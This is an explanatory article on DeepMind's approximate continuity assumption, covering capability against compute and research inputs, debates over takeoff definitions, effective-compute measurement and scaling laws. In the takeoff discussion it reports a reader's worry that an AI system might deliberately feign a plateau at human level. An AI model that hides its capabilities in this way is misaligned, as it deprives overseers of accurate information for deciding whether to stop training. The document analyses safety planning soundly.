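# The approximate continuity assumption: AI capability as a smooth function of compute and research effort, not of calendar time

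## What the assumption says, and how it differs from smooth progress over time

Under the approximate continuity assumption, the general capability of AI systems rises fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers put in more computation, data and research work. General capability means performance across many kinds of task, not a score on one benchmark or a single skill. The assumption does not describe progress over calendar time. Whether developers took ten years or ten days to double what they put in, it would hold so long as the doubling raised capability by roughly as much as earlier doublings had led people to expect.

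The assumption's name comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the laboratory plans to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan is for AI that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume that general capabilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" as developers gain more computation, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. They explicitly assume nothing about the rate of progress in calendar time. The paper's summary states the assumption slightly more loosely, ruling out large jumps "given relatively gradual increases in the inputs". Because of that condition, if a laboratory multiplied its computation a thousandfold between one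 model and the next, an enormous gain in capability would not be evidence against the assumption, since the computation would have jumped too.

Shah and colleagues show why a safety plan needs something like this assumption by imagining a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think a step that large would very likely involve a major problem that nobody foresaw. If capability increases in smaller steps, a developer can test its safety methods along the way and prepare for the next few scale-ups, without yet having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful machines.

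### The other four assumptions

Continuity is the last of five assumptions in the paper:

- Frontier AI will keep coming from the present paradigm, meaning learning and search that run on growing amounts of computation and data, with better algorithms on top (current paradigm continuation).
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people (no human ceiling).
- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and arrival by 2030 is plausible (uncertain timelines).
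- AI systems that do research may speed up the research that produces better AI systems, in a loop that feeds itself (potential for accelerating improvement).
- General capability will not jump relative to inputs (approximate continuity).

The last two assumptions are compatible, though they appear to contradict each other. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, discussed them with Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, in the interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Filan said he had misunderstood the continuity assumption when he first read it. Albanie restated it as rough smoothness with respect to computation and research effort, "but not necessarily something like calendar time". Filan then described how both assumptions could hold: computation might be added at a fairly steady pace while research effort rises sharply because AI systems are supplying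 it. Capability would then increase smoothly with research effort but sharply over calendar time. Albanie agreed.

Continuity also depends on the first assumption on the list. Shah and colleagues concede that a large enough change of paradigm could bring a new set of problems and a different rate of progress, which would put continuity in doubt. They respond that they would have to rethink the entire plan in that case anyway. The claim is therefore about progress within the current way of building AI, which makes it much more modest than a law about intelligence in general.

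### Capability as a function of inputs

A little notation, which the paper itself does not use, makes the distinction hard to lose. Let $x$ stand for inputs, $t$ for time and $C$ for general capability. Then

$$C(t) = f(x(t)).$$

The function $f$ maps inputs to capability, and $x(t)$ describes how fast people or machines accumulate those inputs. Approximate continuity constrains $f$ but not $x(t)$. Most of DeepMind's other assumptions can also be expressed in terms of $f$ and $x(t)$. Current paradigm continuation means that $f$ stays recognisably the same function, no human ceiling means that $f$ does not flatten out at human level, and the potential for acceleration concerns $x(t)$.

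Since inputs grow by multiplication, it helps to count them in tenfold rises, $u = \log_{10} x$. The speed of progress by the clock then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{dC}{du} \cdot \frac{du}{dt}.$$

The factor $dC/du$ is the capability gained from one tenfold rise, and $du/dt$ is the number of tenfold rises per year. The assumption applies only to $dC/du$.

Suppose every tenfold rise in inputs adds 10 points of capability. If inputs grow tenfold every year, capability rises 10 points a year. Inputs could instead grow tenfold in the first year, 100-fold in the second and 10,000-fold in the third. The table compares these two cases with a different world, in which inputs grow tenfold every year but each tenfold rise adds more capability than the one before.

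| Year | Steady inputs, constant returns | Surging inputs, constant returns | Steady inputs, steepening returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inputs ×10, gain 10 | inputs ×10, gain 10 | inputs ×10, gain 10 |
| 2 | inputs ×10, gain 10 | inputs ×100, gain 20 | inputs ×10, gain 20 |
| 3 | inputs ×10, gain 10 | inputs ×10,000, gain 40 | inputs ×10, gain 40 |
| Total after three years | 30 points | 70 points | 70 points |

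Plotted against calendar time, the surging world and the steepening world look identical, with gains of 10, 20 and 40 points in successive years, so that chart alone can't show whether approximate continuity holds. Plotting capability against inputs shows the difference. The surging world gives a straight line, with 10 points gained for every tenfold rise in inputs. A developer who tested its models at every tenfold rise would never be surprised, though in the third year it would have to test every three months instead of every twelve. In the steepening world, the same developer, having seen gains of 10 and then 20 points, would get 40 from the next tenfold rise.

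DeepMind expects something like the surging world if AI reaches expert level at machine learning research. Shah and colleagues accept a "significant chance" that a large discontinuous jump with respect to time would follow. They argue that continuity would still hold, because the acceleration would be in an input, automated research effort. In the notation, part of $x$ comes to depend on $C$, so $x(t)$ can accelerate sharply while $f$ stays as smooth as before.

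The input $x$ combines computation, which developers can count fairly easily, with research effort, which is harder to measure, especially when software does the research. A reader commenting on *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, pointed out that if capability is plotted against computation alone, the curve can become nearly vertical when a system begins to improve itself, because capability can rise while computation stays fixed. DeepMind avoids that vertical line by counting research effort as an input. This seems right in principle, but if people infer research effort from the resulting capability, they can attribute any jump to a burst of effort, and no jump could count as evidence against the assumption. Testing it therefore requires measuring research effort separately. Albanie more or less grants this in Filan's interview, where he says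 that the approach relies on very careful measurement of the models' research capabilities.

### Why mathematical continuity is not the point

In mathematics, a function is continuous if small enough changes in its input produce arbitrarily small changes in its output. That condition is far too weak for this assumption. Kulveit contrasts two cliffs. One is a true step, the Heaviside function, which jumps from one value to another with nothing between. The other looks identical from a distance but is actually a very steep slope.

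Numbers show how little comfort the slope may give. Let capability run from 0 to 100 along an S-shaped curve,

$$C(u) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-20(u - u_0)}},$$

where $u_0$ marks the midpoint of the climb. The curve is continuous, and as smooth as a mathematician could ask for. It also goes from 1 point to 99 while inputs rise slightly less than threefold. A developer whose successive models stand a factor of ten apart could train one that scores close to zero and, on the next try, one that scores close to 100. As Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, a wiki entry on the term, points out, one can model even the most abrupt scenario as a continuous function. Some writers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" for just this reason, according to a survey of the vocabulary by Matthew Barnett, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020).

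A usable version of the claim therefore needs a step size and a tolerance. One way to write it is

$$\left| C(u + s) - \hat{C}(u + s) \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is the step (one tenfold rise in inputs, say), $\hat{C}$ is the forecast that someone would have made from the trend up to $u$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that they can live with. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Kulveit's essay suggested borrowing another idea, Lipschitz continuity, which puts a ceiling on the slope: no step of size $s$ may add more than $L \cdot s$ points, for some fixed $L$. The two conditions are not equivalent. A capability curve could respect a ceiling and still wander unpredictably beneath it, and a very steep curve could be perfectly easy to forecast. DeepMind's wording, "fairly smoothly and predictably", asks for a bit of both. The same commenter proposed a plainer gloss,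 that continuity is a way of making precise the question "will we be surprised by AI competence?"

### How much surprise DeepMind allows

Shah and colleagues give no number for the step or the tolerance. They describe in words which sudden improvements they could accept.

The assumption allows some surprises, but a model should not go from complete inability at a task to reliable success in a single jump. The paper emphasizes "reliably" because the harms it is most concerned about depend on carrying out complex plans. A rough calculation supports this emphasis. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each must succeed, and there are no second chances. A system that manages each step half the time completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts, while one that manages each step nine times in ten completes it about a third of the time. A model that jumped only to the halfway level would therefore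 still almost always fail at such a plan. The paper comes closest to giving a figure in its discussion of the evidence, where the case it counts as truly dramatic is a rise from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling.

Surprises should also be infrequent. A developer can occasionally mount an emergency effort after a surprise, but the paper calls this expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. It adds that less predictable gains require wider safety margins. If gains were wholly unpredictable, adequate protection would be prohibitively expensive.

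Lastly, a surprise should not be too general. If performance leaps on one narrow skill, other skills will probably hold the system back in real tasks. A model that suddenly became superb at proposing new molecules, but was still poor at planning laboratory work, would be less alarming than its best score suggested. (The authors say "probable" here, and the hedge is fair: sometimes the skill that leaps is the one that was holding everything else back.)

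How many surprises count as too many depends on the staff and money available to deal with them, so a large laboratory and a small one might disagree about whether the same event broke the assumption. This dependence is sensible enough for planning, but it makes the claim awkward to test, because a defender can nearly always find a reason why a given leap was small, rare or narrow enough.

A footnote also counts sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump because the implications would be much the same, provided that the acceleration is relative to computation, research effort and data, not time. The steepening world in the table is this kind of case. Its curve need not break anywhere, but if the returns to each tenfold rise kept doubling, a developer would soon be as badly placed as after a jump. The footnote does not specify how drastic the acceleration must be.

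### How writers came to separate smooth from slow

The distinction grew out of an older argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. For years people argued over whether takeoff would be fast or slow, but they used those words for several different questions. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety research, that a single AI system might quickly outstrip the rest of the world. People often described Hanson's view as "slow" takeoff, although, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes, he thought that machine intelligence might make the economy double in size within months. He rejected the idea that one project would leap ahead of all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, defined the speed of takeoff only by how long it would take: minutes,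 hours or days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff by the shape of the growth curve. In 2018 he called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, also focused on shape. She defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict, and measured its size in years of earlier progress. Using that measure, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* judged discontinuities in an ongoing trend to be quite rare. But the measure still depends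 on calendar time. In the toy example, the surging world's 40-point year would count as a discontinuity of sorts, because it equals four years of progress at the first year's rate, even though nothing unusual had happened in the relationship between inputs and capability.

It was also unclear which curve people meant. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the word "discontinuity" misrepresented him. His point was that the designers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, had taken the earlier program AlphaGo apart and rebuilt it, and that the rebuilt system learned along a much steeper curve. He said nobody was claiming that AlphaZero had made huge jumps while it learned. Grace replied that she meant one system doing far better than the system before it, and had never meant jumps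 inside one training run. Approximate continuity uses the word in Grace's sense, since it concerns what successive systems can do.

Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) argues under the heading "Continuous doesn't necessarily mean slow" that continuous progress can be fast. His example was the generative adversarial network, a method for producing images. In 2014 such networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. This quick progress came from papers that each made small improvements on the last and used more computation, rather than from a single project leaping ahead. Barnett defined continuous takeoff as development roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. A few months later, in a survey of definitions, he noted that someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated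 growth in the nineteenth. Extrapolation can therefore fail even without a sudden break if growth itself speeds up.

The June 2020 post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes a sharp break from the earlier curve, a steep slope, and a short stretch of calendar time, and argues that what counts as each depends on the purpose. For instance, if AGI arrives within a very short time, people will probably be too slow to correct course by themselves. But if progress is also continuous, there will be systems nearly as capable that could help them do it. DeepMind responds to this worry in much the same way.

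Kulveit's essay shifted the measure of continuity from calendar time to inputs. Some readers had cited abrupt gains in language models during training as evidence against continuity. Kulveit replied that one should distinguish continuity in real time from continuity in learning, and compared the case to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, where the jump looks much less pronounced if one replaces the time axis with "something like 'learning effort spent'". This is close to DeepMind's later formulation, although Kulveit's learning effort is looser than a list of computation, data and research work.

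The essay drew an objection that also applies to DeepMind's version. The objector asked what practical good a continuous curve does if an AI system goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. Kulveit replied that the developer controls the training, so if there are intermediate stages, someone can notice them and stop, which would be impossible with a discontinuous jump. This is probably the best argument for measuring progress against inputs, because people can control how much more computation a system gets but not the passage of time. It assumes that someone is monitoring the training and that competition lets them stop. The objector doubted the second assumption, and another reader worried that a system might deliberately feign a plateau at about human level.

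People still use the old vocabulary. The LessWrong writer Raemon objects to it in a later post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because in a smooth one AI contributes to AI development throughout. One commenter imagined the first transformative AI needing 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence needing 10³⁴. That is a little over a threefold increase, which might take a year, so the takeoff would be both smooth and short. Ajeya Cotra, in a recent post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. She prefers to measure it by progress in physical technology, and in a footnote to her chart of the fast scenario she says that a graph of the AI systems' own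 cognitive capabilities would show them "rapidly but smoothly growing" throughout.

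## How the inputs are measured: compute, data and research effort

A single symbol for inputs combines computation, measured in arithmetic operations; data, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads); and research work, measured in hours or salaries. A "tenfold rise in inputs" therefore has a clear meaning only if all three rise tenfold together, which they rarely do. Anyone who wants to check whether capability rose smoothly has to measure each input, then either keep them separate or convert them to a common unit. Developers publish little of the information needed for these measurements, and the usual common unit, effective compute, introduces a logical problem.

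### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

$$F \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Since $D$ is already inside the formula, anyone who adds the quantity of data as a separate input counts it twice.

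According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the models of 2030 could train on roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Outsiders can check such figures if the developer discloses $N$ and $D$, or if they can estimate how many chips ran and for how long. For closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, they often have neither option. No reliable public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so these models can't be placed on a graph of capability against compute.

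Even good estimates of total training compute would not be enough to predict capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training follows pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so a plot of capability against total training compute would show capability rising from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while compute fell.

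Compute for reinforcement learning is even harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho writes that there is not enough public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Inference, the running of a finished model, also affects scores. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can score higher if it is allowed to think for longer, even though its training compute has not changed. Lists of benchmark scores therefore include the setting in the model's name, as in "o1-mini-high" or "Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking)". Ho and a colleague, Arden Berg, estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on some mathematics and science tests as a tenfold rise in pretraining compute would have given. A graph that ignores inference can therefore show a jump where a developer only let the model think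 for longer.

### Data

A FLOP count reflects the quantity of training data but not its quality, which seems to matter a great deal. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* described an experiment that separated the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. The experimenters took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The result may not carry over to large models, because a small network has little capacity and gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

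Some of what looks like better data is computation done elsewhere. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Compute figures for such a model usually leave out the teacher's compute. The same applies to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates for another to train on. Data quality has no standard unit, so it is measured either by its effect on performance, as in the experiment, or by what developers pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, according to Ho's article.

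### Experiments and research labour

The final training run uses a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for released models. Scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research took most of the rest. Epoch AI based these estimates on reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses and its own calculations of what each released model cost to train. Figures for other companies are rougher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes, as a first-pass guess, that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory each use about half of their parent company's computing power.

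Experimental compute could count as computation or as research effort, and DeepMind does not specify which in its list of inputs. If a test of the continuity assumption counts only the compute used in the final training run, a laboratory that triples its experiments and finds a much better method will appear to have made a jump in capability without a matching increase in inputs.

Research labour is the least well measured input. The observational estimates of software progress collected in Ho's article combine each model's training compute, some measure of its capability, and its release date. They use calendar time in place of research effort, which is awkward for testing approximate continuity because that assumption makes no claim about calendar time. If a laboratory doubled its research staff and its methods improved twice as fast, these estimates would show the acceleration but not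 its cause.

Research effort can be measured by headcount, although this counts a new graduate and the inventor of a major method equally. Hours worked would be a better measure, but laboratories don't publish them. Both measures lose their meaning as AI systems take over research tasks, because AI agents aren't counted as staff, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth a minute or a week of a person's. Measuring agents' work by the compute they use would count the same operations twice, as compute and as labour, and how far one can replace the other is disputed.

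### Effective compute

The standard way to get back to one axis is to convert better methods into computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date:

$$E = A \times F.$$

If the methods of the reference date needed $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a given level of capability, and today's methods need $10^{24}$, then $A = 3$.

Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 shows why researchers want the correction. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, whereas raw compute would have put it well behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives this comparison as a warning against reading too much into such pairs. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year. More plausibly, OpenAI and xAI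 had different methods and data at the same moment, and the two releases reflect that difference rather than a month of progress.

How much the correction matters depends on $A$. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with $10^{25}$ FLOP and another, two years later, with $2.5 \times 10^{26}$, and the second scores 20 points higher on some scale. Raw compute rose 25-fold, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The table shows the effect of different rates of efficiency gain, all within the range that researchers consider plausible.

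| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute of second model | Tenfold rises in $E$ | Points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3× | 9× | $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 10× | 100× | $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 50× | 2,500× | $6.3 \times 10^{29}$ | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Every row compares the same two models, with the same scores. A developer that promised to test its systems at every tenfold rise in effective compute would have run two rounds of tests going by the first row and four going by the last.

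### How fast efficiency improves

Ho and colleagues estimate $A$ in two stages. Two of them, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, also wrote the DeepMind paper that named approximate continuity, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. The first stage puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability $C$ minus the benchmark's difficulty. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.) This stage uses no information about compute or dates. In the second stage, they assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

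$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is what compute buys and $b$ is the quality of the software, meaning methods and data together. To find $k$, they look within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and the average was $k = 0.168$. With $k$ fixed, they read off $b$ for the models at the frontier and find that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

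$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

That sixfold figure depends heavily on $k$. The LLaMA 2 models give $k = 0.20$ and a gain of about 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20×. A lower $k$ means that compute contributes less, so better software has to account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but have no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from 1× to 50×. Other ways of treating the same data also change the central estimate.

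| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, $k$ from LLaMA families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, $k$ from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, models of similar capability compared directly | 10× | 2–400× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's personal guess, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
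| Dwarkesh Podcast, small controlled training runs | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The range in the last row is narrow because it covers only one set of easy benchmarks, at compute budgets far below the frontier. Parker Whitfill pointed out a different weakness in the observational estimates. In an earlier paper, Ho had assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. In fact, laboratories with better software tend to have more compute too, so it is hard to tell which produced the result. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his earlier estimate. He still thinks that "several times per year" is about right, because quite different approaches give similar estimates. That is a reasonable reading, but this much uncertainty in the horizontal axis can make a capability curve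 look steeper or smoother than it is.

### Where the efficiency came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly few new ideas, although a sixfold gain every year suggests a steady supply of them. The paper started from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that language-model methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

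The researchers first took a small modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time: the activation function, the normalization, the way it encodes word order, and the optimizer. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the older design the Transformer replaced, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

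Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The prediction error above an irreducible minimum fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage in compute grows with scale, nearly doubling every time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

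Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, around $10^{22}$ FLOP, the switch from LSTM to Transformer gives a gain of 352×. The move from the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data to the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives data a larger share, gives another 3.7×. The other changes Gundlach and colleagues include give 2.6×, and together the gains multiply to about 3,360×. The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, make up 88% of that total, counted in logarithms. The factor of 6.5 between this total and the earlier 22,000× has not yet been explained.

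These multipliers are uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×, even with the curve fixed to its measured value at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Ho, discussing an earlier version of the results, calls the extrapolation heroic. The measured difference in slope is more certain, and the main argument depends only on that.

The argument is that compute, more than time, may have driven most of the measured progress. Budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. As they grew, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened steadily, so a plot of efficiency against time would have shown regular exponential progress even in years when nobody invented anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies the difference using the paper's earlier figures for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose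 about 21,400× with the historical growth in compute, but only 155× for someone whose budget had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

If this is right, the formula $E = A \times F$ no longer separates compute from research. The formula assumes that $A$ is the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues find that $A$ depends on $F$. It also depends on which method is used as the reference. They consider a series of ever larger modern Transformers with a further refinement called mixture of experts. Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency of this series improves by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it doesn't improve at all, assuming that the refinement is worth a constant factor of two. Both results are correct, which makes $A$ a poor unit of measurement.

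The value of a research result can depend on how much compute is later applied to it. This is consistent with approximate continuity, which treats compute and research as joint inputs to one function, but it makes the contribution of research effort alone hard to measure. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, and most of the design's value came later, when others supplied the compute. A method can also look mediocre in a small experiment and turn out to be excellent at scale, so a laboratory may not know how valuable its research is until it runs the large model.

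There are reasons not to rely on Gundlach and colleagues alone. They ran no experiments on data and stopped at the methods of 2023, before reasoning models. Ho points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent too, but says the evidence is only suggestive.

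### The circularity objection

Effective compute has a more basic defect as a test of continuity, and the equation $C = k \ln F + b$ makes it easy to see. Nobody observes $b$. It is whatever capability remains after compute has explained its share. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), complains that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this remainder. Suppose someone converts it into an efficiency gain in the obvious way, relative to a reference model with software quality $b_0$:

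$$A = e^{(b - b_0)/k}.$$

Then effective compute satisfies

$$\ln E = \ln F + \frac{b - b_0}{k} = \frac{C - b_0}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = b_0 + k \ln E.$$

Capability is now an exactly straight line in the logarithm of effective compute, whatever the data. If a model used the same training compute as its predecessor but scored 1.1 units higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues, it would make two years of normal frontier progress in one step. Under the formula, this would be a 700-fold gain in efficiency, so the point would still fall on the line. Because a graph like this cannot show a jump, its smoothness is no evidence for approximate continuity.

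Ho and colleagues instead fit a trend in $b$ across many models, and that trend can be wrong. One way to avoid the circularity may therefore be to fix the expected efficiency gain before the next model arrives, then check whether its capability fits. But their estimate of the capability gained each year at fixed compute is imprecise, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units, while the whole frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year. A forecast with that range could accommodate almost nine months of unexpected progress.

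A laboratory can do better by measuring the efficiency of its new methods in small controlled runs and committing to a prediction for the large run. Scale-dependence limits this approach too, because the advantage measured at small scale may overstate or understate the advantage at large scale. Ho's article quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

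### Inputs that could prove the assumption wrong

The assumption becomes testable again if efficiency gains are not counted as an input. One would list what the developer used between two successive models: FLOP in the final runs, including reinforcement learning, FLOP in experiments, hours of human research, and some measure of AI research work. One would also hold inference compute and the testing method constant. If none of these inputs had risen more than, say, threefold, and general capability still far exceeded a forecast made beforehand, approximate continuity would have failed for that step. A brilliant idea that came from ordinary effort would then count as a jump, not as more "effective compute". It should count as one, because the developer could not have anticipated it from its inputs.

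Each measure leaves something out. FLOP is the most objective and the easiest for an auditor to check against chips and running time, but it omits the quality of methods and data, as well as any compute that went into a teacher model. Researcher-hours measure effort directly, but they omit talent and the old ideas that a bigger budget makes useful, so hours from different years are not equivalent.

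Spending puts chips, salaries and purchased data into one currency. But a dollar buys more computation each year as hardware improves, and company totals mix research with the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the share going to research stayed the same, spending on research compute would also roughly triple. Only OpenAI has the figures to check this, and the rise could be much larger if it moved computing power from customers to experiments, or close to zero if it did the reverse.

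## How general capability rises with compute

The claim that general capability rises smoothly with compute rests on two regularities. Extra training compute lowers a language model's prediction error along a very regular curve, and models with lower prediction error tend to score higher on many kinds of test. The evidence for the first regularity is much stronger.

### From compute to prediction error

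During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses: if the model gave the correct token a probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The average loss on unseen text falls with training compute $F$ roughly as a power law:

$$L(F) = L_{\min} + \lambda F^{-\eta}.$$

The term $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and $\eta$ sets how fast it falls as compute grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute, which implies that $\eta$ is about 0.15 and that each tenfold rise in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. If a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.60, models with ten, a hundred and a thousand times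 the compute will have 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21. The absolute gains shrink, but each tenfold rise removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, so plotting that loss against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

This curve extrapolates well. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Using only small runs, they predicted the loss of a run that needed 300 times more compute to within 0.7%. When they trained small models on far more text than usual, the constant $\lambda$ changed but the exponent barely did, so the line shifted but kept nearly the same slope.

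### From prediction error to test scores

DeepMind's argument that general capability doesn't jump relies on three 2024 studies of test scores, since next-token loss is not itself the concern.

David Owen fitted S-shaped curves to scores on two broad collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, as functions of training compute. When he extrapolated through a tenfold rise in compute, the forecasts missed by up to 20 percentage points, so a developer who expected a score of 50% might get anywhere from 30% to 70%. Forecasts this accurate can rule out a leap from guessing to near-perfection, but not a gain or shortfall of 20 points.

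Gadre and colleagues got closer by going through the loss. They found that the average error rate across tasks falls exponentially as loss falls,

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from the data. Chaining this to the power law, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using 20 times less compute than the model itself needed. Single tasks went much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the predictions missed the true error rate by between 26% and 82% of its value, depending on the training text.

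Average scores rise more smoothly with compute than scores on single tasks, partly because independent fluctuations tend to cancel out. If 17 tasks fluctuate independently around their trends, their average fluctuates only about a quarter as much as a single task. The average would still show a jump in general capability, because such a jump would raise scores on many tasks at once.

The selection of tasks is a bigger worry. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. This excludes tasks on which small models show no ability, where one would look for sudden gains. They report that adding such tasks does not invalidate the result. The forecast's precision also depended on fitting it to a model fairly close to the target in compute. When they dropped the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest one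 left had used roughly 280 times less compute than the target, and the relative error for one set of training text rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

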